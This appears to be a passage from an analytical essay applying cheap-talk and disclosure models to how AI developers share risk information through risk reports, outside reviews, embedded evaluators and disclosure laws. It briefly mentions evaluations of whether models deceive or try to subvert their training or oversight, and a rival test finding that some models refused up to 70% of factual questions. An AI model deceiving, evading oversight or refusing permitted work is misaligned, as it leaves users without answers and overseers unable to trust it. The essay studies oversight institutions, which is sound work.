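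The sender cannot credibly report an exact number. If the rival believed the number, the sender would report t + b. Expecting this, the rival would subtract b, and the sender would then exaggerate further. But the sender can credibly report a broad grade, such as low, medium or high, if it never gains by reporting the wrong grade.

The rival responds to each grade with the midpoint of the range it covers. Let aᵢ be the border between two grades, and let aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ₊₁ be the borders on either side. When t is exactly aᵢ, both grades must suit the sender equally well, so its ideal has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

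aᵢ + b = (aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / 4.

Rearranging this shows that each grade must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With n grades, the extra widths are 0, 4b, 8b and so on, which add up to 2n(n − 1)b. They fit on the scale only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1.

| Gap between aims (b) | Most grades possible | Borders between grades | Rival's remaining error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
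| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the report says nothing | none | 0.29 |

A gap of a quarter of the scale is enough to make reports uninformative. The table shows the best case, because another equilibrium always exists in which the rival ignores every report and the sender has no reason to make them informative.

The widest grade is the one the sender is tempted to exaggerate towards. If a developer wants its rivals to slow down and b is 0.05, "high" covers everything from 0.47 to 1. If it wants them to worry less by the same amount, the grades are reversed, so "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.53 and "high" covers only 0.87 to 1. A rival that would accept a risk of at most 0.3 then cannot tell from "low" whether to go ahead. It learns much more when such a developer reports high risk.

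Published risk assessments use broad grades. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how the company's report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Broad grades fit the cheap-talk model but are weak evidence for it, because honest assessors who are very uncertain would also use them.

### Evidence that others can check

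A company can convey more if it can withhold test results but not falsify them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that if a sceptical listener assumes the worst about any missing result, every company with a better result has a reason to publish it, so only the worst results stay hidden.

Listeners cannot assume the worst about a withheld safety result when the company may have an innocent reason for withholding it, such as protecting a trade secret. Companies without such a reason can therefore hide some poor results too. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If there is a 50% chance that a company has an innocent reason, a company without one can hide any result below 0.41. If the chance is only 20%, it can hide any result below 0.31.

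### What developers could see in 2026

Developers had several sources of information about one another in 2026, but the threshold a company actually uses for going ahead is much harder to observe than its written capability threshold.

| Source | Test results | Reasoning | Threshold actually used for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk reports | Some | Much of it | Only a general explanation |
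| Outside reviews | Reviewers see far more than the public | Yes, with criticism | Rarely, though they can dispute a written threshold |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, but companies can redact them | Yes, if they can question staff | Possibly, if they watch decisions |
| Tests of each other's models in 2025 | Yes, for models already released | No | No |
| California and New York disclosure laws | Mostly summaries | Some | No, only written thresholds |

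### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to give evidence about its models, the reasoning behind each assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. That explanation comes closest to revealing the company's actual threshold. But the policy does not require the reports to cover steps the company considered and rejected, so rivals see only the steps it approved.

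Anthropic may redact trade secrets, private information and anything that could help someone cause harm, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. It also promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, which makes a false report riskier because many people would know it was false.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is also the multiple in its threshold for automated research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. It also considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but a rival could not have learned from it how close to two Anthropic thought it was.

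METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So two groups with much of the same evidence could agree about the risk but disagree about whether it called for a response.

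METR also spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. A developer that saw a rival's evidence would therefore still be quite uncertain.

Rivals could not see most of that evidence anyway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since helping every company go faster could do more harm than the curse. But it means Anthropic hides the evidence from the companies that would need it to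 correct their own estimates.

Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November. A deeper problem is that some of the evidence that a release is safe can come from the release itself. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

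### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see a decision while a company is still making it. In October 2026, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

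OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six investigates whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Neither project covers how OpenAI decides what level of risk to accept.

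NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so a rival can judge whether a clean report means that the evaluators found nothing or that they were not allowed to look.

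Evaluators may have interests of their own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that fears losing its access has a reason to soften its report, so it is in the position of the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model.

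An evaluator that works with several companies could collect each developer's judgment of a step and announce only whether a majority favoured it. This would give the developers the protection of a majority vote without revealing trade secrets, provided that they were honest and followed the result. METR has already done something similar with evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and other private information with METR, which wrote one public report on all the companies. But each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.

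### Tests by rivals and duties under the law

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI found, for example, that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more errors. Rivals have little reason to flatter each other, and each brings tests that the other did not design. However, both companies tested models that were already on the market, so the results came too late to inform the original release decisions. Neither company had to explain how it would weigh such results in its own decisions. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker would need to verify more than these tests covered.

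California's SB 53 gives the public somewhat more information. A large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model, and its published safety framework must describe the capability thresholds it uses. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, but the public and rival companies cannot see these. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Incident reports can reveal that a company misjudged a danger, but only after something has gone wrong.

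SB 53 also discourages developers from lying about catastrophic risk, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about it. A company that invented a test result could face a fine of up to $1 million. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and words like "low" have no agreed numerical meaning. A developer could honestly and legally call a risk low when a rival with the same evidence would have called it too high to go ahead.
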